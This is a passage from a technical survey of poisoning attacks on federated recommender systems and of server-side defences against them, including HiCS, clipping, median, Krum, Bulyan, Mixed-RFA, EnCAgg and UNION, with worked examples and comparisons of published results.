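The 2023 experiments used Fed-NCF and Fed-LightGCN on MovieLens-1M and Amazon Digital Music, with the attack starting in epoch 8. The table shows the highest ER@5 that PSMU reached during training. Each cell lists the MovieLens-1M result first, then the Amazon result.

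| Server's rule | Fed-NCF, 0.1% malicious | Fed-LightGCN, 0.1% malicious | Either model, 1% or 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Clipping alone | 0.1 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Clipping with sparsified updating | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Full HiCS | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Adding the memory bank to clipping stopped the attack when 0.1% of clients were malicious. At 1% and above, only the full defence with the row clip worked. One likely reason is that 60 attackers can make the target's row long enough for the server to release it almost immediately, so the bank barely delays them.

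The lengths of honest and false gradients only partly explain these results, and the type of model evidently matters too. On MovieLens-1M, honest clients could outweigh six attackers but not 60, which matches the results for clipping on Fed-NCF. But six attackers still beat clipping on Fed-LightGCN. On the Amazon data, about 46 honest clients would hold an unpopular product, with gradient rows about 0.16 long. These add up to about 7, compared with 16 for the 16 attackers, yet clipping held the attack to 0.0 on Fed-NCF.

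HiCS also kept the target's exposure at zero against the study's other attacks when 0.1% of clients were malicious. However, two of these, random data poisoning and one component of PipAttack, failed even without a defence. Besides PSMU, A-hum was therefore the only separately published attack that could show whether HiCS worked.

The study did not test the client clip and row clip together without the memory bank. That comparison would show whether the bank is necessary once the row clip is in place, which matters because the bank also slows learning from honest clients.

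### Effect on accuracy

Yuan and colleagues present HR@20 as curves and judge that neither HiCS nor clipping alone harmed accuracy for either model on either dataset. On the Amazon data, HiCS improved HR@20, which they attribute to less overfitting. This is plausible because the row clip mainly shortens the longest rows, which usually belong to popular items.

However, the Amazon result is weak evidence that HiCS does little harm to accuracy, because the undefended model had little accuracy to lose. HR@20 is on the order of 0.01 on Amazon, compared with several tenths on MovieLens-1M. The evidence that HiCS preserves the accuracy of a recommender that works well therefore comes from a single dataset.

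### Short training runs

Most published curves cover about 20 epochs, with around 12 after the attack begins. This is short for a defence that works partly by delay.

Suppose 60 attackers would need three epochs, with a total update length of 60 per epoch, to put a film on every list. If the row clip limits the film's update to 1.16 per epoch, covering the same distance takes about 155 epochs. An exposure of zero after 12 epochs could therefore mean that HiCS stops the attack or only slows it. Honest clients' updates would oppose the attack more strongly as the film's score rose, so the film might never reach the top, but only a longer experiment could show this.

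A long delay may be enough if training ends when the model converges, as it did in these experiments. A real service usually keeps training as people watch or buy new things, which gives attackers more time.

### Slower learning of rare items

Sparsified updating holds back honest gradients in the same way as false ones. If the server releases 10% of the rows in each round, it needs at least ten rounds to update every item once. Over 20 rounds, an item gets two updates on average, and popular items get more.

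Suppose a catalogue has ten items and the server releases one row per round. A popular item's row grows by 4 each round, and the other nine grow by 0.45 each. For the first eight rounds, the server updates only the popular item. The first rare item gets an update in round 9, when its row reaches 4.05, and after 15 rounds only four of the nine have been updated.

The bank keeps the waiting gradients, so rare items can partly catch up later. But the gradients are out of date by then, since clients computed them with older user embeddings. New items may be affected most because few clients have them and their embeddings start untrained, and this loss would barely change average HR@20.

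### Shared weights outside the item table

HiCS does not defend Θ, because Yuan and colleagues expect the honest clients' gradients to outweigh any false ones. Every client that trains a neural model sends gradients for Θ, so attackers lack the advantage they have on a rare item, which few honest clients update. But if the server simply adds the gradients, one very large gradient can still outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. HiCS withstood PSMU, an attack that also sends false gradients for Θ, but this result supports their argument only for that attack.

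Other attacks, such as A-hum and the related A-ra, rely more on these weights because they poison the learned interaction function. Zhang and colleagues tested both in their work on popular item embeddings. With 5% malicious clients on MovieLens-100K and no defence, both attacks reached every user of a neural model. On matrix factorisation, which has no learned interaction function to poison, A-hum reached 31% of users and A-ra only 0.1%. The server could reduce this risk by also clipping the gradients for Θ.

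### Running HiCS on an existing server

HiCS fits the basic protocol well. The server needs only the gradients that clients already upload, with no clean data, extra messages or new software on the devices. The defence also handles random sampling and runs on all three model types.

The server can clip each upload as it arrives, add it to the bank and then delete it, so the bank takes no more memory than the item table. On MovieLens-1M, the server's only other work is to compute and rank 3,706 row lengths per round.

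Only the client clip needs individual gradients, so the server could run the other steps under secure aggregation. But without the client clip, a single client could raise the average length by any amount, unless clients proved that their uploads were within the limit, as they do in RoFL.

If the server uses Adam after HiCS, it can cancel part of the row clip, just as it can with ordinary clipping.

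### Later tests

In 2024, Yin and colleagues tested HiCS against their own attack, PoisonFRS. Its fake users choose a fixed embedding that resembles those of popular items and keep pulling the target item's embedding towards it. Training ran for 300 rounds and fake users joined in round 50, so the attack had far more time than PSMU did in the original experiments. The table shows the share of genuine users who had the target item in their top five recommendations when the clipping limit was 3. "ML" stands for MovieLens.

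| Dataset | Fake users | Plain mean | Clipping | HiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 0.03% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Steam | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Yelp | 0.03% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Yelp | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ML-10M | 0.03% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ML-10M | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ML-20M | 0.03% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ML-20M | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

HiCS made a substantial difference only on MovieLens-10M with 0.03% fake users, and ordinary clipping did better there. On Steam, 0.03% of users is a single account, which still got the target item onto 98% of recommendation lists.

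These results are consistent with the concern that many small steps add up over a long run, but they may not be a fair test of the original design. Yin and colleagues describe HiCS as a memory bank followed by an adaptive clip and do not mention the client clip. If their implementation left it out, a few very long updates could have loosened the row clip. The defence might still have failed with the client clip, since clipping alone also failed in seven of the eight cases.

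Their experiments did not confirm or refute the original result against PSMU either, because the attack failed to get its target items into any user's recommendations even without a defence. They attribute this to sparse data, which make the fake users' random histories a poor imitation of real ones.

HiCS had mixed results against FedRecAttack, in which the attacker knows some of the honest users' interactions. With 0.1% fake users, HiCS reduced the target's exposure from 0.91 to 0.28 on Steam but raised it from 0.22 to 0.57 on Yelp. The memory bank may have caused the increase by slowing the training of items that competed with the target.

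Two more recent studies tested ordinary clipping but not HiCS. In the work on popular item embeddings, clipping stopped both A-hum and PIECK on matrix factorisation, but neither on the neural model. PIECK sends false gradients only for item embeddings, so the neural model's weakness isn't limited to Θ. On matrix factorisation, HR@10 was about two percentage points lower with clipping than without it, but with only 943 users this difference could be due to chance.

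The subgroup attack by Yan and colleagues also worked against clipping. On the Steam dataset, with 0.2% of clients malicious, it put the target item in the top ten recommendations of every user in the chosen group, whichever of seven defences the server used.

Other researchers have adapted the method for systems without a server. *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (2024) proposes that each user's device clip the gradients it receives from its neighbours and apply sparsified updates itself. Three of the researchers who proposed HiCS have since worked on a defence that changes how clients train. *Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training loss that keeps the embeddings of popular and unpopular items apart, which makes it harder for an attacker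 to disguise an unpopular item as a popular one.

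## Replacing the sum with the median, trimmed mean, Krum and related rules

Clipping shortens a false gradient but still adds it to the total. Other defences replace the sum with a rule that gives extreme gradients little or no weight. These rules come from statistics and general federated learning, where researchers often assume that honest inputs are similar.

### Six rules on one set of gradients

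Suppose seven clients send two-number gradients for the same film. Clients 1 to 5 are honest and sampled the film as an unchosen item. They send (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4). Client 6 is also honest, but its user chose the film, so it sends (−7, −7). Client 7 belongs to an attacker who wants to promote the film, and it sends (−12, −12).

The six honest gradients have a mean of (0.5, 0.5). The mean of all seven is (−1.29, −1.29), which moves the embedding in the direction the attacker wants. Below, *n* is the number of gradients and *f* is the number of malicious gradients the server prepares for. In this example, *n* = 7 and *f* = 1.

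**Coordinate-wise median.** The server sorts the values in each coordinate *k* and takes the middle one:

$$D_k = \operatorname{median}(g_{1k}, \ldots, g_{nk})$$

The first coordinates, in order, are −12, −7, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, so their median is 1. The second coordinates are the same seven numbers, so their median is also 1.

**Trimmed mean.** The server drops the *b* lowest and *b* highest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If $g_{(i)k}$ is the *i*-th smallest value,

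$$D_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} g_{(i)k}$$

According to *KeTS* (2025), *b* should be at least the number of attackers. With *b* = 1, the server drops the −12 and an honest 4. The remaining five values average −0.2, so the film's embedding still moves slightly in the attacker's direction.

**Krum.** The server scores each gradient by its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, a set called *N*ᵢ, and uses the gradient with the lowest score:

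$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{g}_j \rVert^2$$

Client 4's four nearest neighbours are at squared distances of 1, 1, 2 and 8, so its score is 12, the lowest of any client. Client 6 scores 468 and client 7 scores 1,118. Krum returns client 4's gradient, (2, 2).

**Multi-Krum** averages the *m* gradients with the lowest Krum scores. If *m* is 6, it leaves out only the attacker and returns exactly the honest average. If *m* is 5, it also leaves out client 6 and returns (2, 2).

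**Bulyan** combines Krum with trimming. In a simple version, the server keeps the *n* − 2*f* gradients with the lowest Krum scores. For each coordinate, it then averages the *n* − 4*f* kept values closest to their median. Here the server keeps clients 1 to 5, whose values are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, and averages 2, 2 and 1 to get 1.67.

**Geometric median.** The server finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients:

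$$D = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{g}_i \rVert$$

Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median treats each gradient as a whole. It has no direct formula, so the server approximates it in steps. The benchmark *SoK* (2025) describes RFA, which uses a smoothed version of the Weiszfeld algorithm. This algorithm starts from an estimate, weights each gradient by the inverse of its distance from that estimate, and takes the weighted average as the next estimate. Starting from the plain mean, the first step moves each coordinate from −1.29 to 0.27, and later steps approach 1.21.

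| Rule | Result in each coordinate |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest gradients | 0.5 |
| Plain mean | −1.29 |
| Median | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.2 |
| Krum | 2 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging six | 0.5 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging five | 2 |
| Bulyan | 1.67 |
| Geometric median | 1.21 |

If client 7 sent (−1000, −1000) instead, the plain mean would fall to −142, but the robust results would not change. Most of them still differ noticeably from the honest average because they give client 6 too little weight.

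### What the rules guarantee

Each rule needs a minimum number of gradients to tolerate *f* malicious ones.

| Rule | Minimum number of gradients | For 1 attacker | For 16 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 33 |
| Krum | 2*f* + 3 | 5 | 35 |
| Bulyan | 4*f* + 3 | 7 | 67 |

Bulyan therefore tolerates just under a quarter of gradients being malicious, and the other rules tolerate just under half. Krum's condition ensures that a malicious gradient is never judged only by its distance to other malicious gradients. With 2*f* + 3 gradients, each has *f* + 1 neighbours, but at most *f* − 1 of a malicious gradient's neighbours can also be malicious, so at least two are honest.

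Sources disagree about how many gradients, *m*, Multi-Krum can average. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) requires *n* − *m* to exceed 2*f* + 2, which would allow the server to average only two of the seven gradients in the example. The proof by Bareilles and colleagues covers any *m* up to *n* − *f*, as long as fewer than half the gradients are malicious. Their version of Krum also counts one more neighbour, so it would choose client 1 instead of client 4 in the example.

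The guarantees limit the error relative to how much honest gradients differ. In the example, the honest gradients vary so much that even the smallest possible κ, 1/5, allows an error about three times as long as the honest average. A rule could meet the guarantee and still move the film's embedding in the wrong direction.

### Applying the rules item by item

Comparing whole uploads works badly in a recommender, especially for Krum. If two clients have no items in common, the squared distance between their uploads is

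$$\lVert \mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{g}_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{g}_i \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{g}_j \rVert^2$$

When no uploads overlap, Krum selects the one with the smallest norm. That upload may come from someone who has used the service very little, or from an attacker who sends a single row for one target. In the same case, Multi-Krum drops the uploads with the largest norms, which often come from the most active users.

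Running each rule separately for each item avoids this. The median and the trimmed mean already work on one coordinate at a time, so the only change is to ignore missing rows. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median must measure distances only between rows for the same item.

The server then needs a value of *f*, the number of false gradients, for each item, and attackers can choose which items to target. Zhang and colleagues could not apply the trimmed mean or Krum against the capped versions of their sparse-aggregation attack, because both rules require the number of false gradients to be the same for every item, and in this attack it varied.

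Many items also receive too few gradients for these rules to work. On MovieLens-1M, with 50 clients per round and each client sampling one extra film for every film its user chose, the average film gets three or four gradients, which is too few for Krum to tolerate even one attacker. On Amazon Digital Music, if every client takes part, about 46 honest clients and 16 attackers could send gradients for an unpopular product, which is enough for Krum but not for Bulyan. These figures are calculated from dataset averages, not taken from the papers. The server needs a fallback rule for items with too few gradients, and an ordinary mean would leave those items open to attack.

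Using a median also makes the update smaller. The basic protocol adds gradients together, but a median is only about as long as one typical gradient. For a film with 900 similar gradients, the median gives a step about 900 times smaller than the sum. The server has to scale the result up or use an optimiser such as Adam that largely cancels the difference. Otherwise, the model may be inaccurate because it has barely trained.

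### Item-level Krum

Yuan and colleagues adapted Krum for their comparison with HiCS. For each item, their version selects the gradient closest to the mean of all the other clients' gradients. This is simpler than Krum but loses its main protection. If $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is the mean of all *n* gradients, the distance the server compares is

$$\left\lVert \mathbf{g}_i - \frac{n\bar{\mathbf{g}} - \mathbf{g}_i}{n-1} \right\rVert = \frac{n}{n-1}\lVert \mathbf{g}_i - \bar{\mathbf{g}} \rVert$$

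The rule therefore picks the gradient closest to the plain mean, which a single attacker can move. In the seven-client example, it selects client 1. If client 7 sends (−100, −100) instead of (−12, −12), the mean moves to about (−13.9, −13.9) and the rule selects client 6. Client 6's gradient is honest, but using it alone raises the film's score, as the attacker wants.

Two cooperating attackers can do more than one attacker can, since one can move the mean close to the other's gradient. Ordinary Krum prevents this by ignoring distant gradients when it scores each gradient, so results for item-level Krum are weak evidence about ordinary Krum.

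### Results from 2022 and 2023

The first tests in recommenders found that several of these rules badly reduced accuracy. *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an untargeted attack in which malicious clients label the items that best match a user as unchosen and the worst matches as chosen, then train on these labels. It compared five defences against this attack and several older attacks on MovieLens-1M, with 5% of clients malicious.

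The median, trimmed mean and Krum could reduce accuracy more than some attacks did without a defence. Multi-Krum and clipping reduced it only slightly. Of the five defences, only clipping fully stopped the older attacks, and none fully stopped FedAttack.

Wu and colleagues show these results in a chart and describe the losses as huge. However, a defence could do more harm than the weakest attacks by reducing accuracy only a few percent. On BERT4Rec, a model that predicts the next item in a sequence, flipping labels without any defence in place reduced HR@5 by only 3%, from 0.0550 to 0.0533, while FedAttack reduced it by 17%.

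Yu and colleagues reached similar conclusions when 1% of clients were malicious. The trimmed mean and Krum severely reduced accuracy even without an attack, while Multi-Krum and clipping did not. However, neither Multi-Krum nor clipping stopped the study's own clustering attack.

The 2023 comparison by Yuan and colleagues used their targeted attack, PSMU, with 0.1% of clients malicious. Each cell of the table shows first whether the rule reduced the target's exposure, then whether it preserved accuracy.

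| Server's rule | Fed-NCF, MovieLens-1M | Fed-NCF, Amazon | Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens-1M | Fed-LightGCN, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| Item-level Krum | Yes / no | No / no | Yes / no | No / no |
| Median | Yes / no | No / no | Yes / no | No / no |
| Trimmed mean | Yes / yes | Yes / no | Yes / yes | No / no |
| Clipping | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
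| HiCS | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |

The trimmed mean did well on MovieLens-1M with both models, which conflicts with the two other studies. The experiments differ in their models, training losses and number of clients per round, so how much the rule reduces accuracy evidently depends on the set-up. On Amazon, HR@20 was only about 0.01 without a defence, so the accuracy results there are less informative.

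The median fails on Amazon even though attackers would supply only about 26% of the gradients for an unpopular product, or 16 of 62. If the 16 false values all lie at the low end of the list, the median moves from the middle of the honest values to about a third of the way up. User embeddings point in different directions, so honest values can lie on both sides of zero, and even a modest shift may be enough to push the product's embedding the attackers' way in every round.

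### Why honest gradients look like outliers

All three studies blame the loss of accuracy on differences in users' tastes, which make some honest gradients look unusual.

Wu and colleagues projected the gradients onto a two-dimensional plot. Most of the many outliers came from honest clients, and the malicious gradients were spread much like the normal ones. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with their attack when they plotted gradients every ten rounds.

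Sparse uploads probably contributed to the damage as well. Two users with identical tastes can send very different uploads if they have seen different films. Neither study describes applying its rules item by item, and counting missing rows as zeros could explain much of the damage.

Wu and colleagues use batches of 16 clients. If each client samples one other film for each film its user chose, the average film in MovieLens-1M appears in the data of only one or two clients per batch. A median that counts zeros stays at zero unless at least eight clients push a value in the same direction, so the model would learn very little about most films. Krum has a similar problem when applied to whole uploads, because it keeps one client's upload and discards the other 15. Multi-Krum keeps several, which may be why it reduced recommendation quality much less.

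This suggests that the early results partly reflected a poor fit to sparse data, not only different tastes. Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason for adapting the rules to work item by item: applying them to the whole item table skews the embeddings towards zero.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

The most complete recent comparison is in Yan and colleagues' 2026 study of subgroup attacks. The table shows accuracy on Steam with 0.2% malicious clients and the attack running in every case. Without a defence, the attack reduced HR@10 only from 7.97% to 7.86%, so most of the remaining differences in accuracy come from the defences.

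| Server's rule | HR@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.86% | 3.54% |
| Multi-Krum | 7.78% | 3.58% |
| Bulyan | 7.70% | 3.56% |
| Trimmed mean | 7.43% | 3.48% |
| Krum | 6.95% | 3.29% |
| Clipping | 6.50% | 3.47% |
| Median | 6.21% | 2.47% |

Multi-Krum is again among the least harmful rules, and the median is the most harmful, reducing HR@10 by about a fifth. On MovieLens-1M, the median reduced HR@10 from 7.85% to 6.85%. The trimmed mean looks much less harmful than it did in 2022 and 2023. Clipping looks worse by HR@10 but barely changes NDCG@10. With 3,753 users, chance could produce a difference of about 1.2 percentage points in HR@10, so only the losses for clipping and the median are clearly larger than noise.

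Although these rules reduced accuracy only slightly, the subgroup attack still reached its chosen users on Steam under all of them. In the 2025 experiments on popular item embeddings, the median stopped the attack on matrix factorisation but not on a neural model. The newer studies weaken the claim that all these rules ruin accuracy, but they do not show that the rules stop attacks reliably.

### Keeping the median and its neighbours

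Yan and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps the median update and adds a few updates close to it. This should recover some of the information from honest clients that a median discards. They present it as a possible mitigation and do not test it in their main experiments.

Those experiments do include a similar rule, Bulyan, whose second stage averages the values nearest the median. It preserved accuracy well on Steam but sometimes made the subgroup attack stronger, which Yan and colleagues attribute to indiscriminate filtering that weakens sparse honest updates. Bulyan's first stage may be responsible for some of this, so the result does not show how the simpler proposal would perform.

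In the seven-client example, the median is 1 in each coordinate and the honest average is 0.5. Averaging the median with the two nearest values gives 1.33, and averaging it with the four nearest gives 2. The added values all come from the majority, so they move the result further from client 6. Including nearby values may therefore make training smoother for typical users without helping those with unusual tastes.

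### Mixed-RFA

Qin, Luo and Chu (2025), in *DARTS*, studied recommenders that predict the next item from the order of a user's past choices. They found that the geometric median often reduces accuracy significantly, so they proposed Mixed-RFA, which blends it with an ordinary average. The server takes three steps each round:

1. It computes the weighted average of the clients' updates.
2. It computes their geometric median, using the same weights.
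3. It combines the two, with a setting λ that controls the share of the average.

$$\mathbf{v} = \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{w}_i + (1-\lambda)\,GM(\mathbf{w}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{w}_m; \alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_m)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is client *i*'s update and αᵢ its weight. In their experiments λ is 0.3, so the geometric median contributes 70%.

In the seven-client example, with equal weights, the blend gives 0.3 × (−1.29) + 0.7 × 1.21 = 0.46, very close to the honest average of 0.5. But this result depends on the attacker sending a fairly small gradient. If client 7 sends (−100, −100), the blend falls to about −3.3. One client can shift an average by any amount, and the 0.3 weight reduces that shift without limiting it. The server would need to clip the updates first to set a limit.

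Qin and colleagues tested Mixed-RFA against their own attack, DARTS, using SASRec, a widely used sequential model. Training lasted at most 30 rounds, with every client taking part in each round.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | ER@5, no defence | ER@5, Mixed-RFA | ER@10, no defence | ER@10, Mixed-RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.05% | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
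| MovieLens-1M | 0.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steam | 0.05% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Steam | 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Steam | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The defence stopped three malicious accounts on MovieLens-1M but not twelve. With only 0.1% of clients malicious, the target item still reached the top ten lists of 85% of users on MovieLens-1M and 44% on Steam. Mixed-RFA kept the success of two older attacks close to zero, but those attacks had achieved very little in the top five even without a defence.

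The undefended figures are also inconsistent. For 0.1% malicious clients on MovieLens-1M, the paper gives an ER@5 of 0.889 in one table and 0.989 in another, and for 0.05% it gives 0.670 and 0.970. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the failure at 0.2% is clear.

The undefended SASRec model had an HR@10 of 0.106 on MovieLens-1M and 0.314 on Steam, but the paper reports no HR or NDCG for a model trained with Mixed-RFA, with or without an attack. Mixed-RFA adds the average mainly to preserve accuracy, so the experiments do not test its central claim.

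Sparse uploads may also weaken the geometric median itself, because it combines whole updates. If clients' uploads have equal norms and no items in common, they are all equally far from their average, and by symmetry the geometric median is that average. An attacker with an upload of the same norm would then have as much influence over its target as under plain averaging. This is an extreme case, since real uploads overlap and sequential models have many densely shared weights, but it suggests that an item-by-item version would be worth testing.

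### Fit with the existing protocol

These rules meet most of the compatibility requirements. The server reads only the gradients that clients already upload, needs no clean dataset and sends no extra messages, and honest clients train as before. The rules need no history, so they can run on a new random sample of clients every round. They run on matrix factorisation, neural and graph models, although their protection varied between models in the experiments.

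The main difficulty is choosing *f* for each item. Only the median and geometric median avoid this, and even they fail once attackers supply most of an item's gradients.

For 1,000 average MovieLens-1M clients, the server must keep about 85 MB of non-zero rows for comparison. With that many clients, item-by-item Krum compares about 16,000 pairs of clients for an average film, or about 59 million pairs over the catalogue if all films were equally popular. Each comparison covers only 32 numbers, so the item-by-item method takes far less arithmetic than comparing whole item tables.

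In their ordinary form, all these rules conflict with secure aggregation. The geometric median could partly avoid the conflict because each Weiszfeld step is a weighted average. Each client could compute its own distance from the current estimate and send a masked, weighted update for the server to add up. This would require new client software and several exchanges per round, and an attacker could claim a larger weight than the rule would give its gradient.

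## Filtering updates by their content, with and without help from clients

Clipping and the robust averages act on a gradient's length or its distance from the others, so an attacker can evade them by keeping false gradients short and close to honest ones. Content filters use other signs, such as a gradient's direction or its effect on the item table. Some of these filters work without changing client training, while others change how honest clients train so that false gradients are easier to recognise.

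### Comparing gradients instead of parameters

In some federated recommenders, each client runs the Adam optimiser on its own device and uploads updated parameters instead of a gradient. *Robust Federated Recommendation System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that honest and false uploads can look almost the same in these systems.

The cause is the momentum in Adam's two running averages, *m* of the gradient and *v* of its square. If the server sends out the averages $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{v}$, a client with gradient *g* computes

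$$m = \beta_1\bar{m} + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v = \beta_2\bar{v} + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

and moves the parameter by *m*/√*v* times the learning rate, apart from two small corrections. With the usual settings, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999, so most of *m* comes from earlier rounds. Suppose both averages are 1, an honest client's gradient is 1 and an attacker's is −1. The honest client gets an *m* of 1 and the attacker gets 0.8, while *v* is 1 for both. The gradients are opposite, but the parameters move in the same direction and by similar amounts.

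An attacker can sometimes match an honest client's parameters exactly, because a large gradient raises both *m* and √*v*. The table shows a case where $\bar{m}$ is 0.1 and $\bar{v}$ is 0.001.

| Client | Gradient | *m* | *v* | Step (*m*/√*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.0010 | 3.29 |
| Attacker | 22.55 | 2.345 | 0.5095 | 3.29 |

The harm comes through the averages, which clients also upload and the server combines for the next round. With the attacker's value of *v*, a later honest gradient would have about 1/22 as much influence on the step. Averaging the attacker's value with those of other clients reduces this effect.

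Chen and colleagues have the server recover each client's gradient from its upload. The server knows $\bar{m}$, so it can compute

$$g = \frac{m - \beta_1\bar{m}}{1-\beta_1}$$

For the attacker in the table, that gives (2.345 − 0.09)/0.1 = 22.55. The server then runs Krum on the recovered gradients and combines the uploads of the clients that Krum selects.

The tests used four datasets, with 20%, 30% and 40% of clients malicious and reversing the sign of their gradients. The filter did better than applying Krum, the trimmed mean or the geometric median to parameters. On data from the music site Last.fm with 40% malicious clients, its Precision@1, the share of top recommendations that match a held-out choice, was 33.7% higher than the best alternative's.

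This is a narrow test. An attacker is unlikely to control a fifth of a large service's users, and Chen and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. They show that matched parameters damage an undefended model, but leave that attack out when they compare defences.

Their theorem adds little assurance. It shows that if the selected gradients stay within some total distance of the honest ones, the averages and parameters do too. But it also assumes that every gradient, including false ones, has a limited length, so over a fixed number of rounds the distance condition holds for any filter, even one that discards nothing.

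A server that follows the basic protocol receives gradients directly, so it does not need to recover them. For such a system, the paper is mainly an argument against switching to parameter uploads.

### Clustering compressed gradients

Krum and the trimmed mean both need an estimate of the number of attackers, which can change every round if malicious clients sometimes behave honestly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, replace the estimate with a few clients that the server knows to be honest. At least two are necessary. Each round, the server takes these steps:

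1. It compresses every gradient to two numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the uploads differ most.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients' points, sorts them and picks one about a fifth of the way up as its radius.
3. It groups the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that starts a cluster where points are dense and extends it to any point within the radius. Points that no cluster reaches are outliers.
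4. It keeps the cluster that holds the known honest clients, or the one nearest to them, and drops any member more than three radii from all of them. It discards the other clusters but keeps the outliers for now.
5. A small neural network generates artificial gradients around the edge of the honest cluster.
6. The server clusters again with the artificial gradients included. It averages the real gradients that now belong to the honest cluster and discards everything else.

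The artificial gradients link unusual honest users to the main cluster. Suppose the gradients lie on a line, the radius is 1, and the honest cluster ends at 3. An honest user with unusual tastes has a gradient at 4.6, too far away to join. If the network places several artificial gradients at 3.8, each is 0.8 from both the cluster and the outlier, so DBSCAN connects them. A false gradient at 9 stays outside. But a false gradient at 4.6 would join just as easily, so the method depends on attackers' gradients being further from the cluster than those of unusual honest users.

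The tests used MIND, a Microsoft news recommendation dataset whose small version has 50,000 users and 65,238 articles. The next table gives AUC, the percentage chance that the model scores a clicked article above an unclicked one, so random guessing gets 50. UA-FedRec is the untargeted attack on news recommenders mentioned earlier. The Min-Max attack makes gradients as harmful as possible while keeping them within a set distance of honest ones. DPFLA and FLGuardian are earlier clustering defences.

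| Server's rule | No attack | UA-FedRec, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% malicious | UA-FedRec, 60% malicious | Min-Max, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 65.2 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| Median | 54.1 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| Krum | 52.9 | 58.4 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.3 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| FLTrust | 62.7 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| DPFLA | 65.0 | 64.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 49.2 |
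| FLGuardian | 64.6 | 63.7 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| EnCAgg | 65.2 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 64.0 |

Without an attack, EnCAgg was about as accurate as the plain mean. Its AUC was 0.03 points lower, and its NDCG@10 was slightly higher. The median and Krum brought the model close to random guessing even without an attack.

Only EnCAgg kept the model useful when 60% of clients were malicious, because it uses known honest clients, while most of the other rules treat the larger group as honest. The artificial gradients contributed much less. In a test on MIND with 10% malicious clients, Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell by about 0.1 points when they removed the generator, compared with 0.7 when they removed the compression.

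The experiment differs from the systems in the rest of this report in two ways. It had only 50 clients, so each client can't have represented a single user unless most of the dataset went unused. The news model also computes each article's vector with a shared encoder, so every client trains the same weights and aggregation is dense.

On a sparse item table, the compression could hide a small targeted attack. Suppose one client in a thousand sends a gradient of length 1 for a film that no honest client holds. The variance in that direction is only about 0.001. If honest uploads also have length 1 and vary more in at least two other directions, PCA drops that direction and the false gradient lands near the middle of the plot, where it looks ordinary. If 10% of clients were malicious, the variance would be 0.09, which is much harder to miss. The lowest malicious share in the MIND tests was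 5%.

### UNION's extra training task

ClusterAttack, the clustering attack by Yu and colleagues described earlier, is difficult for a server to detect from uploads alone because the attacker keeps the norm of each false row close to that of an honest one. On MovieLens-1M with 1% malicious clients, it cut HR@5 from 0.108 to 0.065 (40%) for SASRec and from 0.0355 to 0.0245 (31%) for matrix factorisation. With 0.5% malicious clients, the matrix factorisation score fell to 0.0300.

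The same paper proposes a defence called UNION, which gives honest clients a second training task that spreads item embeddings apart. For each item *i* in the user's history, the client picks another item *i*⁺ from the history and 15 items the user hasn't chosen. It then adds this contrastive loss to its usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cl} = -\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_{i^+}}}{e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_{i^+}} + \sum_{j=1}^{15} e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j}}$$

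An item's loss is low when its embedding resembles those of other items from the same history and differs from the rest. If the dot product is 1 for the pair from the history and 0 for the 15 others, the loss is 1.87. If ClusterAttack has made all the embeddings alike, every dot product is equal and the loss is 2.77. Training by honest clients reduces this loss, which pushes clustered items apart again.

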